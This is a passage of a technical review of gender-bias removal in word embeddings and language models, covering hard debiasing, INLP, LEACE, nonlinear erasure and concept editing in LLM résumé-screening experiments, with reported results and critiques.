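Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured the gender bias that remains after debiasing. They compared hard-debiased word2vec vectors with the originals, and did the same for GN-GloVe, a 2018 embedding trained to concentrate gender in the last coordinate of each vector so that users can drop it. They first removed the words that are gendered by definition, using the lists that came with each method, then scored each remaining word's bias as its projection on he − she in the original embedding.

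In the first experiment, they took the 500 most male-biased and the 500 most female-biased words and split them into two groups using k-means, an algorithm that groups vectors by distance. The algorithm had no gender labels. They then measured how often the groups matched the words' original bias, where chance would be 50%.

After debiasing, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it may still be close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour measure is therefore the number of a word's nearest neighbours that were male-biased before debiasing. They correlated this number with the word's own original bias, first for the whole vocabulary and then for professions.

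The classifier test used a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries. It was trained on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and then predicted the original gender lean of the other 4,000.

| Test | word2vec | Hard-debiased | GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Neighbour correlation, all words | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |
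| Neighbour correlation, professions | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

They also ran the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how close two sets of words, such as career and family words, are to male and female first names. In the hard-debiased vectors, male and female names still differed significantly in their association with career versus family words, maths versus arts words, and, just barely (p = 0.047), science versus arts words.

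This refutes premise 3, that nothing else carries the bias, when the deleted part is one gender direction. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the direction is a way to measure a word's gender association but "does not determine it". They worry that a system such as a résumé filter could learn to prefer men from implicitly male words, without ever using "he" or "she".

These results do little to challenge the other premises. The direction carried some of the bias, since every score in the table fell. A larger subspace might carry all of it. Gonen and Goldberg didn't run any system that uses the vectors, so their results don't show how much the remaining gender information would affect that system's decisions.

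The clusters may also reflect more than gender stereotypes. The male-biased words included "rookie", "training camp", "teammates" and "knee surgery", and the female-biased ones "bra", "breastfeeding", "diets" and "watercolors". An algorithm could sort many of these correctly by separating sport from everything else, and "breastfeeding" is arguably not a stereotype. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, make a similar point about "engineer" and "car", which may be close for reasons that have little to do with gender. So 50% accuracy is probably the wrong target for debiasing. The résumé filter could still discriminate, though, because a topic that correlates with gender works as well for that as gender itself.

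### Was it the wrong direction?

One possible reply is that the idea was right and the direction was slightly off. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proved what projection can guarantee. Algorithms like word2vec and GloVe in effect fit a table M of how strongly words occur together, so that the entry for w and x is the dot product of w's vector with a second vector for x. Under their assumptions (a perfect fit, and second vectors that are the word vectors times a constant λ),

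M(w, he) − M(w, she) = λ w · (he − she)

If w has no component along he − she, the right side is zero, and w behaves exactly as if the training text had linked it equally to both words. But this holds only for pairs whose differences have been removed. Covering all ten pairs requires removing the full span of their differences, which can have up to ten dimensions, rather than just the first principal component. Even then, the result doesn't cover "policeman" and "policewoman" if their difference lies outside that span. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this as one reason the clusters survive. The theorem also covers only a word's links to the gendered pairs, not its links to other neutral words.

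Removing more than one direction didn't solve the problem either. Hall Maudslay and colleagues found that a single component explained just over 40% of the variation in their own vectors, so they removed two and also equalised thousands of paired first names. On news text, none of three WEAT tests then showed a significant bias, but the purity of the gender clusters fell by only 11% on news text and 1% on Wikipedia. Randomly swapping gendered words and names in the training text before training new vectors reduced purity by 58% and 39%. Projection also damaged factual gender information. Even with the best projection variant, the error rate on analogies that should survive, such as "boy is to girl as nephew is to niece", rose from 9.3% to 27.1% on news text and from 8.7% to 18.8% on Wikipedia.

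They took this as a sign that gender bias is not linear in embedding space. A year later one of them, Cotterell, tested that idea with Vargas in *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (2020) and found no support for it. Their nonlinear versions of hard debiasing did no better than the linear one, and they concluded that a linear subspace is a suitable assumption. That is a fair conclusion about how the two kinds of removal compare, but neither removed the bias completely. After linear removal, a classifier still recovered the original gender lean of 70% of word2vec words and 76% of GloVe words, down from about 97% and 98%.

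### Double-Hard Debias

*Double-Hard Debias* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known attempt to repair the method. They hypothesized that word frequency distorts the gender direction. They trained GloVe vectors twice, the second time with extra copies of sentences containing "boy". The length of the difference between the vectors for "boy" and "girl" changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for "man" and "woman", although the meaning of "boy" had not changed.

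Earlier work had found that the strongest principal components of an embedding largely reflect word frequency. Wang and colleagues therefore remove one of these components before they apply hard debiasing. To choose it, they remove each component in turn, apply hard debiasing, and cluster the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words. They choose the component whose removal makes the clusters match gender least. This was the second component for GloVe and the eighth for word2vec.

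They also used each set of GloVe vectors to train a system that links pronouns to people, then tested it on WinoBias. The gap is the difference in F1 between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences.

| Measure | Original GloVe | Hard debiasing | Double-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match gender (top 500 of each) | 100% | 62.1% | 55.5% |
| WinoBias gap, ambiguous grammar | 29.0 | 19.7 | 7.7 |
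| WinoBias gap, grammar settles the pronoun | 15.2 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| F1 on ordinary text | 66.5 | 66.2 | 66.4 |

Deleting two directions out of 300 removed almost three quarters of the gap on the harder sentences, which is strong evidence for localisation. Hard debiasing alone removed a third of that gap, and most of the gap on sentences where grammar determines who the pronoun refers to. The WinoBias results are stronger evidence than the clustering results, because Wang and colleagues chose the extra component by its clustering score and then reported the same kind of score as a result. They didn't report a classifier test like Gonen and Goldberg's. The association of names with career and family stayed significant, with an effect size of 1.53, compared with 1.55 after hard debiasing and 1.81 originally.

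If the extra component reflects only word frequency, there is still one gender direction, and the first method estimated it poorly. But the search chooses a component by how much its removal breaks up the gender clusters, not by how well it tracks frequency, so a second component that carries gender would pass just as well. In the toy example, the search would pick the second coordinate. Removing it leaves (0, 0, 0.4), (0, 0, 0.3) and (0, 0, 0.4), which all point the same way. This removes the clusters, but also whatever else distinguished a nurse from an engineer.

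Du and Joseph (2020) provide a more direct test in *MDR Cluster-Debias* because they looked for a better single direction. They took the words nearest to "he" and "she", found the first principal component of the whole set, and removed it from GloVe vectors. K-means clustering then matched gender only 53% of the time, close to chance. But a support vector machine still predicted the words' original gender lean with 80% accuracy, and the neighbour correlation for professions was 0.74. Removing one direction can therefore stop k-means from separating words by gender while leaving most of the gender information recoverable.

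First re-embedding the vectors with a non-linear method reduced the classifier's accuracy to 51.8%, a nearly perfect result. But the system that used the vectors still had a WinoBias gap of 13.9, only slightly smaller than the 14.4 with ordinary hard debiasing. The gap with the original vectors was 20.5. Accuracy at classifying film reviews as positive or negative also fell from 80.9% to 68.5% on one of two datasets.

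### One direction or many

Researchers disagree partly because they count different things as gender. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) found "roughly one important gender direction", with the rest of the subspace looking much like a random one. That may well be true of how pairs like "he" and "she" differ. Other researchers studied the relations between neutral words. *A Causal Inference Method for Reducing Gender Bias in Word Embedding Relations* (2019) treats bias in those relations and bias along the gender direction as two separate things to remove, and *Nurse is Closer to Woman than Surgeon?* (2020) defines a score for how many of a word's neighbours are there because of gender. Under both approaches, zero projection on g is not enough to show that a word is free of gender bias.

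Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) re-examined the question in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, using GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors. The first component explained about 48% of the variation among gender pairs, the first five nearly 80% and the first ten over 93%. Removing the first component brought the average projection on the gender direction close to zero in all three embeddings, but their way of measuring it nearly guarantees this result. WEAT scores fell more slowly and sometimes rose again as they removed more components, and no single component had a large effect on the scores. Each additional removal also moved the vectors further from their starting positions, and words tended to lose more of their original neighbours.

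WEAT is unreliable, so its erratic results are weaker evidence than the classifier results. Ethayarajh and colleagues showed that with single words, WEAT can score "door" as more male or more female than "curtain", depending on whether the two are compared with "masculine" and "feminine" or with "man" and "woman". But the classifier and clustering results agree. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) recounts an argument from 2020 that gender information is distributed across hundreds of directions. Iterative nullspace projection removes many directions one at a time, though some later erasure methods need to remove only one to stop linear probes from detecting gender.

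## Removing every linear trace of gender from a representation

Hard debiasing removes a direction derived from a list of word pairs such as "she" and "he". Later methods, called linear erasure, use examples labelled by gender instead. They edit the vectors until no linear probe, which predicts gender from a weighted sum of a vector's coordinates, does better than guessing. They can therefore remove cues that nobody would think to list, and they work on both word vectors and a language model's representations.

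### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the loop that Elazar and colleagues used on BERT. INLP trains a linear probe, projects the probe's weight vector w out of every representation, and repeats until a new probe does no better than guessing. Each new w is perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so with two classes, n rounds remove n directions.

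Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of removal on GloVe word vectors, and a linear probe's accuracy at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds, which removed directions learned from data, lowered the accuracy to 54.4%, while removing ten hand-picked differences like woman − man lowered it only to 80.7%.

INLP also fixed some of the problems that Gonen and Goldberg had found with hard debiasing. K-means clusters no longer matched gender, and male and female names no longer differed significantly in their association with career, maths or science words. But the correlation between a profession's original bias and the bias of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

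A more realistic test used *Bias in Bios*, a dataset of almost 400,000 short online biographies, each labeled with a gender and one of 28 professions. BERT turned each biography into a vector of 768 numbers, and a classifier predicted the profession from it. The gap for a profession is the share of its women whom the classifier labels correctly minus the same share for men. Before the edit, this gap tended to be higher in professions with more women, with a correlation of 0.883.

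INLP lowered the correlation to 0.470 and the typical gap (the root mean square over professions) from 0.184 to 0.095. It also lowered accuracy at predicting professions from 80.9% to 75.2%. It used 300 probes, so it deleted up to 300 of the 768 dimensions.

Removing fewer directions can hide most of the linear signal. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, compared two edits of image vectors from CLIP. Replacing 100 of the 512 coordinates with neutral values lowered a gender probe's accuracy only from 94.7% to 94.0%. Removing ten INLP directions for gender lowered it to 59%, while probes for race and age lost less than a percentage point. This is good evidence that a small subspace can hold most of the linear gender signal even if no small set of coordinates does. However, removing ten directions for race also lowered the gender probe's accuracy, to 68%.

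### One direction or three hundred

Ravfogel and colleagues took the number of rounds as a sign that dozens to hundreds of directions span the gender subspace. But in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) projected out a single direction, the difference between the class averages. This kept linear probes from detecting gender in word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and it changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

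An invented example with two coordinates shows how both results can be true. Texts about women average (0.5, 0) and texts about men average (−0.5, 0), so only the first coordinate differs by gender on average. Both coordinates have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8 because both rise and fall with the text's topic. A good probe uses the second coordinate to cancel out the topic, so its weights are proportional to (1, −0.8).

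INLP projects out (1, −0.8). This disables the probe, but the two averages still differ by (0.39, 0.49), which is 62% of the original distance, so a second probe can detect gender. Projecting out (1, 0) instead makes the averages equal in one step. INLP's long list of directions is therefore weak evidence that BERT spreads gender over hundreds of dimensions. The list may be long largely because INLP removes the directions that probes use instead of the direction in which the averages differ.

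Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, also arrived at one direction. Their method, RLACE, is a game between a probe with weights θ and a projection P that may delete only a fixed number of dimensions:

min over θ, max over P of Σ loss(yₙ, θ · Pxₙ)

Here xₙ is a vector and yₙ is its gender label. The probe is trained to minimize its total error, while the projection is trained to maximize that error. Removing one dimension was enough to prevent linear probes from detecting gender.

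### LEACE and the least change

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe can extract class information from a set of vectors if and only if all classes have the same average vector.

To see why equal averages are enough, take a probe with the score w · x + b. Its average score for texts about women depends only on their average vector, and the same goes for texts about men. If the average vectors are equal, so are the average scores. The probe is trained to minimise a loss, such as cross-entropy, that is convex in the score. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss within each group is at least as high as the loss at the group's average score. So the probe does no better than one that ignores the text and always gives the same score.

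Equal averages are also necessary. If the averages differ, a probe that gives every input the same score can lower its cross-entropy by adding a small weight in the direction of the difference.

Many edits make the averages equal, including one that sets every vector to zero. LEACE considers all edits of the form Px + b and picks the one that moves the vectors least, measured by the average squared distance between old and new. With two classes, the general formula reduces to

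r(x) = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

where δ is the difference between the class averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the vectors. The fraction in brackets is a reading of gender that corrects for correlated noise, and the edit subtracts that multiple of δ. So LEACE measures gender along one direction and subtracts along another, while ordinary projection removal uses the same direction for both.

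In the two-coordinate example, ordinary projection along δ turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂). LEACE turns it into (0.8x₂, x₂), replacing the first coordinate with its best linear prediction from the second. Both edits make the averages equal, but the mean squared change is 1 for the projection and 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 for LEACE. Belrose and colleagues prove that the LEACE edit is the smallest under every distance that comes from an inner product.

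A small change can still destroy useful information. In the example, the difference between the classes accounts for 0.25 of the 0.36. The other 0.11 is variation within each class that the second coordinate can't reproduce. LEACE removes that variation whether or not it matters for some other task.

In practice, LEACE removes far fewer dimensions than INLP. To hide 18 parts of speech in BERT, Belrose and colleagues removed 17 dimensions with LEACE. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left probes above chance.

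### The biography test

They then repeated the biography test on BERT's last layer, where LEACE reduced both measures of bias by more than half. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392, and the typical gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

The remaining correlation of 0.392 is hard to interpret. With 28 professions, it is only just significant at the 5% level. It also measures whether the gaps follow the share of women, not how large they are, so the typical gap is more useful here.

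When Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier to the edited vectors, its accuracy rose to 78.1%, but the typical gap went back up to 0.158, only a fifth below its original value. A developer who erased gender and then trained a classifier on the result would get this larger gap.

This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns the averages for all women and all men. The gap for nurses compares female nurses with male nurses, and their averages can differ even when the overall averages are equal. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated this problem in *Null It Out*, and trained each INLP probe on biographies from a single, randomly chosen profession.

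### Equal averages with the gender intact

Suppose one class has vectors at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the other at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes average (0, 0), so δ is zero, the data already satisfy the theorem's condition for linear erasure, and LEACE subtracts nothing. The product x₁x₂ still identifies the class, because it is 1 for every vector in the first class and −1 for every vector in the second.

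A transformer could compute something equivalent with two neurons. One outputs x₁ + x₂ when that sum is positive and zero otherwise, and the other does the same for −x₁ − x₂. Their outputs add up to 2 for the first class and 0 for the second.

Equal averages guarantee that linear probes can't reduce their loss, but not that they all have chance accuracy. In this example, a probe that minimises cross-entropy on the four points ends up with zero weights and a probability of 50% for everything. But a straight line that separates (1, 1) from the other three points classifies three of the four correctly.

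Deleting the first coordinate would erase all information about class, because each class would then have one vector at 1 and one at −1. Deleting the direction (1, 1) would leave the classes distinguishable, because the first would collapse to a single point while the second stayed spread out. A method could not use the averages to choose between these deletions and would have to compare the full distributions of the two classes.

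### Recovering gender with nonlinear probes

Real representations behave somewhat like the four points. After 35 rounds of INLP, a small neural network still recovered gender from GloVe vectors with 85.0% accuracy, although a nonlinear support vector machine did no better than chance. So if one nonlinear probe fails to recover gender, that is poor evidence that the information is gone.

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tested this systematically in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*. A kernel probe is a linear probe on a longer list of features computed from the vector. With a polynomial kernel of degree two, the list includes products such as x₁x₂, so the probe would solve the four-point case. The researchers applied RLACE's game in this larger feature space, then trained a network to turn the result back into ordinary word vectors.

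The edit cut the accuracy of a probe with the same kernel from above 99% to between 49% and 75%, depending on the kernel. But a neural network with one hidden layer recovered gender with 97% accuracy whichever kernel the edit used. An edit made with one polynomial kernel even failed against a probe using a polynomial kernel with different settings, which reached 98% accuracy.

They also measured how strongly male and female names were associated with science and art. Linear and nonlinear erasure reduced the WEAT effect size by almost the same amount, from 1.56 to about 0.74, probably because WEAT adds up cosine similarities, which depend mostly on linear structure. For this kind of bias, linear erasure may remove most of what any erasure can.

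Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023), in *TaCo*, found the same weakness in transformers fine-tuned to predict professions from biographies. LEACE and RLACE prevented linear probes from detecting gender in four models, but a two-layer network could still detect it. TaCo splits the final representation into 20 components, estimates how much each contributes to predicting gender and to predicting the profession, and deletes those that contribute most to gender relative to profession. This made gender considerably harder for nonlinear classifiers to recover, with little loss of accuracy in predicting professions.

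Jourdan and colleagues are right that no model can recover the information in the components TaCo deletes, but the remaining components can also contain gender. They acknowledge that some components mix gender with profession. A probe can also infer gender from profession. If the vectors still reveal that someone is a nurse, it can guess "woman" and usually be right. Removing explicit gender markers from the text doesn't solve the problem either. A RoBERTa model trained on biographies without them still predicted gender with 90% accuracy, compared with 99% for the original texts.

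### What nonlinear erasure costs

In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) tried to match the whole distributions of the two classes, as the four-point case requires. Their method, LEOPARD, learns a projection that keeps r dimensions and deletes the rest, chosen to minimise the maximum mean discrepancy between the two classes. With the kernel they use, this distance is zero only if the distributions are identical. The best version applies LEACE first.

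Keeping 150 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's biography vectors lowered a nonlinear gender probe's accuracy from 99.4% to 55.9%. Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5%, so erasure was nearly complete. But accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.0% to 65.5%.

Keeping more dimensions preserves more of the profession. These are results for nonlinear profession classifiers trained on the edited vectors:

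| Dimensions kept | Profession accuracy | Typical gender gap | Correlation with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 (no edit) | 79.5% | 0.156 | 0.84 |
| 350 | 72.7% | 0.104 | 0.27 |
| 250 | 70.1% | 0.106 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 54.1% | 0.082 | 0.01 |

With 250 dimensions, the correlation has almost disappeared, but two thirds of the typical gap remains. Even with 50 dimensions, where the classifier gets almost half of the professions wrong, more than half of the gap remains. Saillenfest and Lemberger conclude that strong erasure by projection often requires deleting a large subspace. This is evidence against a small removable part, at least if "removable" means that no probe of any kind can find gender afterwards.

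In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) fully erased gender from BERT's biography vectors without restricting themselves to projections. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to rewrite the vectors, each reducing a measure of statistical dependence between vector and gender. It brought the accuracy of nonlinear probes for gender down to about chance. The best earlier method in their comparison, which didn't include LEOPARD, left accuracy 8 to 14 points above chance.

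Vectors from Llama-3.2-1B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B lost less information about professions than vectors from BERT or GPT-2. When the training also used profession labels, DeepSeek's vectors lost very little. Akbari and colleagues infer that the trade-off between removing gender and keeping profession information reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a real-world link between the two that no model could avoid.

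*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) used an autoencoder to remove gender while losing even less of the other information. An encoder turns the original vector x into a new vector z, and a decoder has to reconstruct x from z and the gender label. Since the decoder receives gender separately, z doesn't need to contain it, and training penalizes statistical dependence between z and gender. With gender probe accuracy at about 56%, BERT's vectors kept about 74% profession accuracy, compared with 56% to 61% for Obliviator. Llama-3.2-1B's vectors kept about 81% profession accuracy, but with gender probe accuracy at 63%.

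They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of gender, z contains no trace of gender but keeps everything else in x. The proof assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of gender. This is false in the biographies, where profession is correlated with gender, so no edit can keep the profession perfectly and leave no statistical trace of gender. They add that erasure doesn't guarantee fairness.

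So gender can be made hard to detect even with nonlinear probes, and doing this has quickly become easier. But these successes do little to support the idea that a small part of the representation carries the bias, because LEOPARD deleted 618 of 768 dimensions to bring probe accuracy close to chance, and the autoencoder replaces the entire vector.

### When protection carries over to a classifier

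Most people who erase gender from representations care about the decisions that a later classifier makes from the edited vectors. *Null It Out* argued that a linear classifier can't use information that linear probes can't find. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) showed that, under certain assumptions, this holds when the classifier chooses between two labels, but it can fail when there are more.

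A classifier with two labels, say "interview" and "reject", draws one straight boundary through the space. Anyone who tries to guess gender from its decisions can at best assign one gender to each side of the boundary. That guess is itself a linear gender probe, which the erasure has already made useless. The proof covers probes that output one of two fixed probabilities, depending on the side. The paper also derives a bound for data with equal numbers of women and men. If no linear probe beats chance accuracy by as much as ε, the total difference between the decisions for women and for men is at most 4ε. This bound requires a limit on probe accuracy, which equal averages alone don't provide.

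The argument fails with four labels. A linear classifier with a softmax output can assign a separate label to each quadrant of the plane, and in the four-point case the label then determines the class. Each boundary between two labels is still a straight line, but combining several boundaries lets the classifier extract information that no single boundary can provide.

They tested this on BERT's biography vectors after applying RLACE. Classifiers that chose between two professions leaked very little about gender. But when they trained a classifier specifically to leak gender, four to eight labels were enough to recover it almost perfectly. Those labels weren't professions, so the result shows that leakage is possible, but not that an ordinary profession classifier leaks this much. The gap widened again after Belrose and colleagues refitted their 28-way classifier, which suggests that some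 bias does return in ordinary use, whether through such leakage or through differences within professions.

### What a proof at one layer covers

A language model's last step is also a softmax classifier, with tens of thousands of words as labels. Suppose a researcher applies LEACE to the vector from which GPT-2 computes its word scores, with texts about women and texts about men as the classes. The score of "she" minus the score of "he" is a weighted sum of that vector's coordinates, so after the edit the average difference is the same for both classes.

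This guarantee about the model's output isn't enough for debiasing. LEACE doesn't change the overall average vector, so if the model favoured "he" by one point on average before the edit, it will still favour "he" by one point on average in each class afterwards. The guarantee also doesn't cover texts outside the two classes, such as "The nurse said that", where nobody's gender is given. And because the classes consist of texts that do state a gender, the edit interferes with the model's use of factual gender. On average, the model would lean towards "she" no more after texts about women than after texts about men.

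At an earlier layer, the proof covers even less of the output. Neurons in later layers can compute nonlinear features like the one in the four-point case. Attention heads can bring in gender from tokens that the researcher didn't edit, and later layers can rebuild what the edit removed. The edit also makes the class averages equal only on a particular set of texts, and they may differ again on others. A proof of linear erasure therefore rules out linear use of gender at one layer, on text like that used to compute the edit, but it doesn't show that the model's output is unbiased.

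Belrose and colleagues tried to extend the guarantee with concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. They fit the edits in layer order because each one changes the vectors that the next layer receives. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, scrubbing parts of speech raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised the error to 3.24, so a researcher using only that method would greatly overestimate how much the model relies on parts of speech.

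Scrubbing removes only linear information. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the vectors, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. This is because, in the worst case, a vector could contain gender in encrypted form. They tested scrubbing on parts of speech, not gender, and call for experiments on narrower concepts that check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

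## Editing gender directions inside a running language model

A proof about one layer doesn't show how the model will behave after the edit. Karvonen and Marks tested this by editing gender and race directions inside language models while the models screened job applicants, and counting who got an interview. Their experiment is the strongest recent evidence for removable directions because it measured bias in the models' decisions, and the edit removed most of that bias, usually with little loss of general ability.

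### The hiring test

Karvonen and Marks made paired résumés from 111 real ones from people in information technology, varying the candidate's race as well as gender. Every prompt contained one of four warnings against bias, the shortest of which was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. The warnings seemed to work in this simple setting. Mistral Small 24B selected men for interviews only 0.3 percentage points more often than women, averaged over the four warnings.

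Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The warnings stayed in place, but gaps of up to 12 points appeared in interview rates, favouring women over men and Black candidates over white ones.

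The largest gap was racial. With Meta's company description, the average gender gap was 6.8 points in Mistral Small, 6.1 in GPT-4o and 4.9 in Claude Sonnet 4. The gap could be larger for a single prompt. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to be selective and give its reasons, it selected 49.6% of the women and 35.6% of the men for interviews under one version of the prompt.

Deleting the phrases in Meta's description about people from all backgrounds, which might have explained the direction of the gaps, made little difference. The models' written reasons did not help explain the gaps either. Claude Sonnet 4 reversed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, but its explanations never mentioned gender or race.

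Later audits mostly find an advantage for women. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while models from 2024 onwards favoured women or showed no gap. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men. In ten pairs of models that differed only in this training, the training increased the female advantage about fivefold. In Olmo-3-32B, the training's effect on how gender influenced the decision was close to zero in the early layers and large by the final layer.

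Fuentes and Mueller, however, found no significant gap in hiring rates when they used a modified version of this task with three smaller models. They didn't test the edit.

### Affine concept editing

Karvonen and Marks found the directions using short scenarios about hiring, credit and similar decisions, which a language model had written for an earlier discrimination study by Tamkin and colleagues. These were different from the texts on which they wanted to fix the model's bias. Using different texts made the experiment harder, since Nguyen and Tan had found that race subspaces transferred poorly from one prompt template to another.

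The edit is called affine concept editing, or ACE. At each layer, it starts with the average representation of all tokens in the texts about women, r₊, and the same average for the texts about men, r₋. Some coordinates vary much more than others for reasons unrelated to gender, so Karvonen and Marks divide each coordinate of the difference between the two averages by its standard deviation σ and then rescale the result to length 1:

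u = (r₊ − r₋) / σ, rescaled to length 1

Next they compute how far each average extends along u, and take the midpoint:

b = ½ (r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

While the model runs, they move every representation v to that midpoint along u and leave the rest of it unchanged:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

They do the same for race, at every token and in every layer.

Suppose texts about women average 7 along u and texts about men average 5. The midpoint is 6, so a token at 6.8 moves to 6. Ordinary projection removal would move it to 0. Either way, every token ends up with the same value along u, so that value no longer distinguishes gender. But projection removal also removes the 6 units shared by texts about men and women, which later layers may depend on.

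This probably helps explain why setting the components to zero in early tests worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small but damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they couldn't give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suspect that Gemma-3's unusually large activations make it more sensitive. If so, the failure is evidence about the size of what they subtracted, and only weak evidence that gender is entangled with everything else in those models.

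ACE doesn't guarantee linear erasure, even at a single layer. LEACE makes the averages for women and men identical, but ACE does so only if dividing by σ leaves the direction of the difference unchanged. Suppose the averages differ by (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2. Then u is about (0.89, 0.45), and after the edit the averages still differ by (−0.2, 0.4), about a third of the original distance. A linear probe could still detect gender there. This is compatible with Karvonen and Marks's goal, which was to stop gender from influencing decisions. They say an edited model may still associate nurses with caregiving.

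### What happened to the gender gap

Karvonen and Marks report that the edit usually reduced bias to under 1%, and always to below 2.5%. Their main figures show results for race, and an appendix covers gender. Averaging their published interview rates over the four warnings gives these gender gaps in percentage points, where positive numbers favour women.

| Model | Meta, before | Meta, after | General Motors and selective, before | General Motors and selective, after |
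|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 6.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.3 | −0.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 2.6 | 0.7 | 3.5 | −1.0 |

The edit clearly helps on real résumés, even with directions learned from synthetic scenarios, but it works less completely for gender than for race. In Mistral Small with Meta's description, the racial gap went from 11.6 points in favour of Black candidates to 0.6 in favour of white candidates, while about a third of the gender gap remained.

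The 2.5% limit also holds only for averages. With one of the warnings, the gender gap in Gemma-3 12B grew from 3.6 to 5.4 points. Some of this is noise, because each warning produced about 222 pairs of decisions and one changed decision moves the gap by 0.45 points. The improvement in Gemma-3 27B amounts to one or two decisions per warning.

The edit also worked when the résumé revealed race only indirectly. With names removed, models favoured applicants who belonged to the alumni network of a historically Black college over those from comparable, mostly white universities. In Mistral Small, editing with directions learned from other signals of race changed this 7.6-point gap to a 1.0-point gap favouring applicants from the mostly white universities. This is good evidence that the directions capture more than particular names. Karvonen and Marks ran no equivalent test for gender, such as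 one using membership of a women's sports team.

The test for side effects was MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. Mistral Small lost 0.10 points, Gemma-2 27B lost 0.48, Gemma-3 27B lost 1.11 and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.71.

The interview rates are another check on selectivity, and the pattern is clearest for race because its gaps were larger. In Mistral Small with Meta's description, the rate for white candidates hardly changed, from 33.9% to 33.2%, while the rate for Black candidates fell from 45.5% to 32.7%, so the edit removed Black candidates' advantage and did little else. In Gemma-3 12B, both rates rose to about 67%, from 48.3% for white candidates and 58.6% for Black candidates. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias, but that can't explain why Black candidates, who already had the advantage, also did much better. The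 edit must have made this model's screening less strict.

Karvonen and Marks don't compare their edit with one along random directions, so we don't know how much of the gap a random edit would have closed. They also removed gender and race together, so the table doesn't show the effect of removing the gender direction alone. Random damage seems an unlikely explanation for the results on Mistral Small, which lost almost no accuracy on MMLU and kept its rate for white candidates. It is harder to rule out for Gemma-3 12B.

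### How local the edit is

The edit changes only one gender component per layer, in representations with thousands of dimensions, but it reaches every token in every layer. Its success could mean that a single layer passes gender on to the decision, or that dozens of layers each contribute a little. The model could even be rebuilding the gender signal after each edit, since the next layer's edit would remove it again. Telling these possibilities apart would require editing fewer layers and measuring how much of the gap returns.

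A hiring gap appears only if the model picks up the candidate's gender from the name and pronouns and also tends to treat women and men differently. ACE can close the gap by blocking the gender information while leaving that tendency in place, much as deleting names from applications stops an employer from discriminating by name without changing the employer's attitudes.

These results are good evidence that a model's use of a candidate's stated gender depends largely on one direction per layer, but much weaker evidence about where the preference for women is stored. They also don't apply directly to prompts like "The nurse said that", where the text gives no gender to block and the bias is the model's association of the profession with a gender. The edit might still weaken that association, because it also moves the representation of "nurse" to the midpoint, but Karvonen and Marks didn't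 test prompts of this kind.

### Removing a component at one layer

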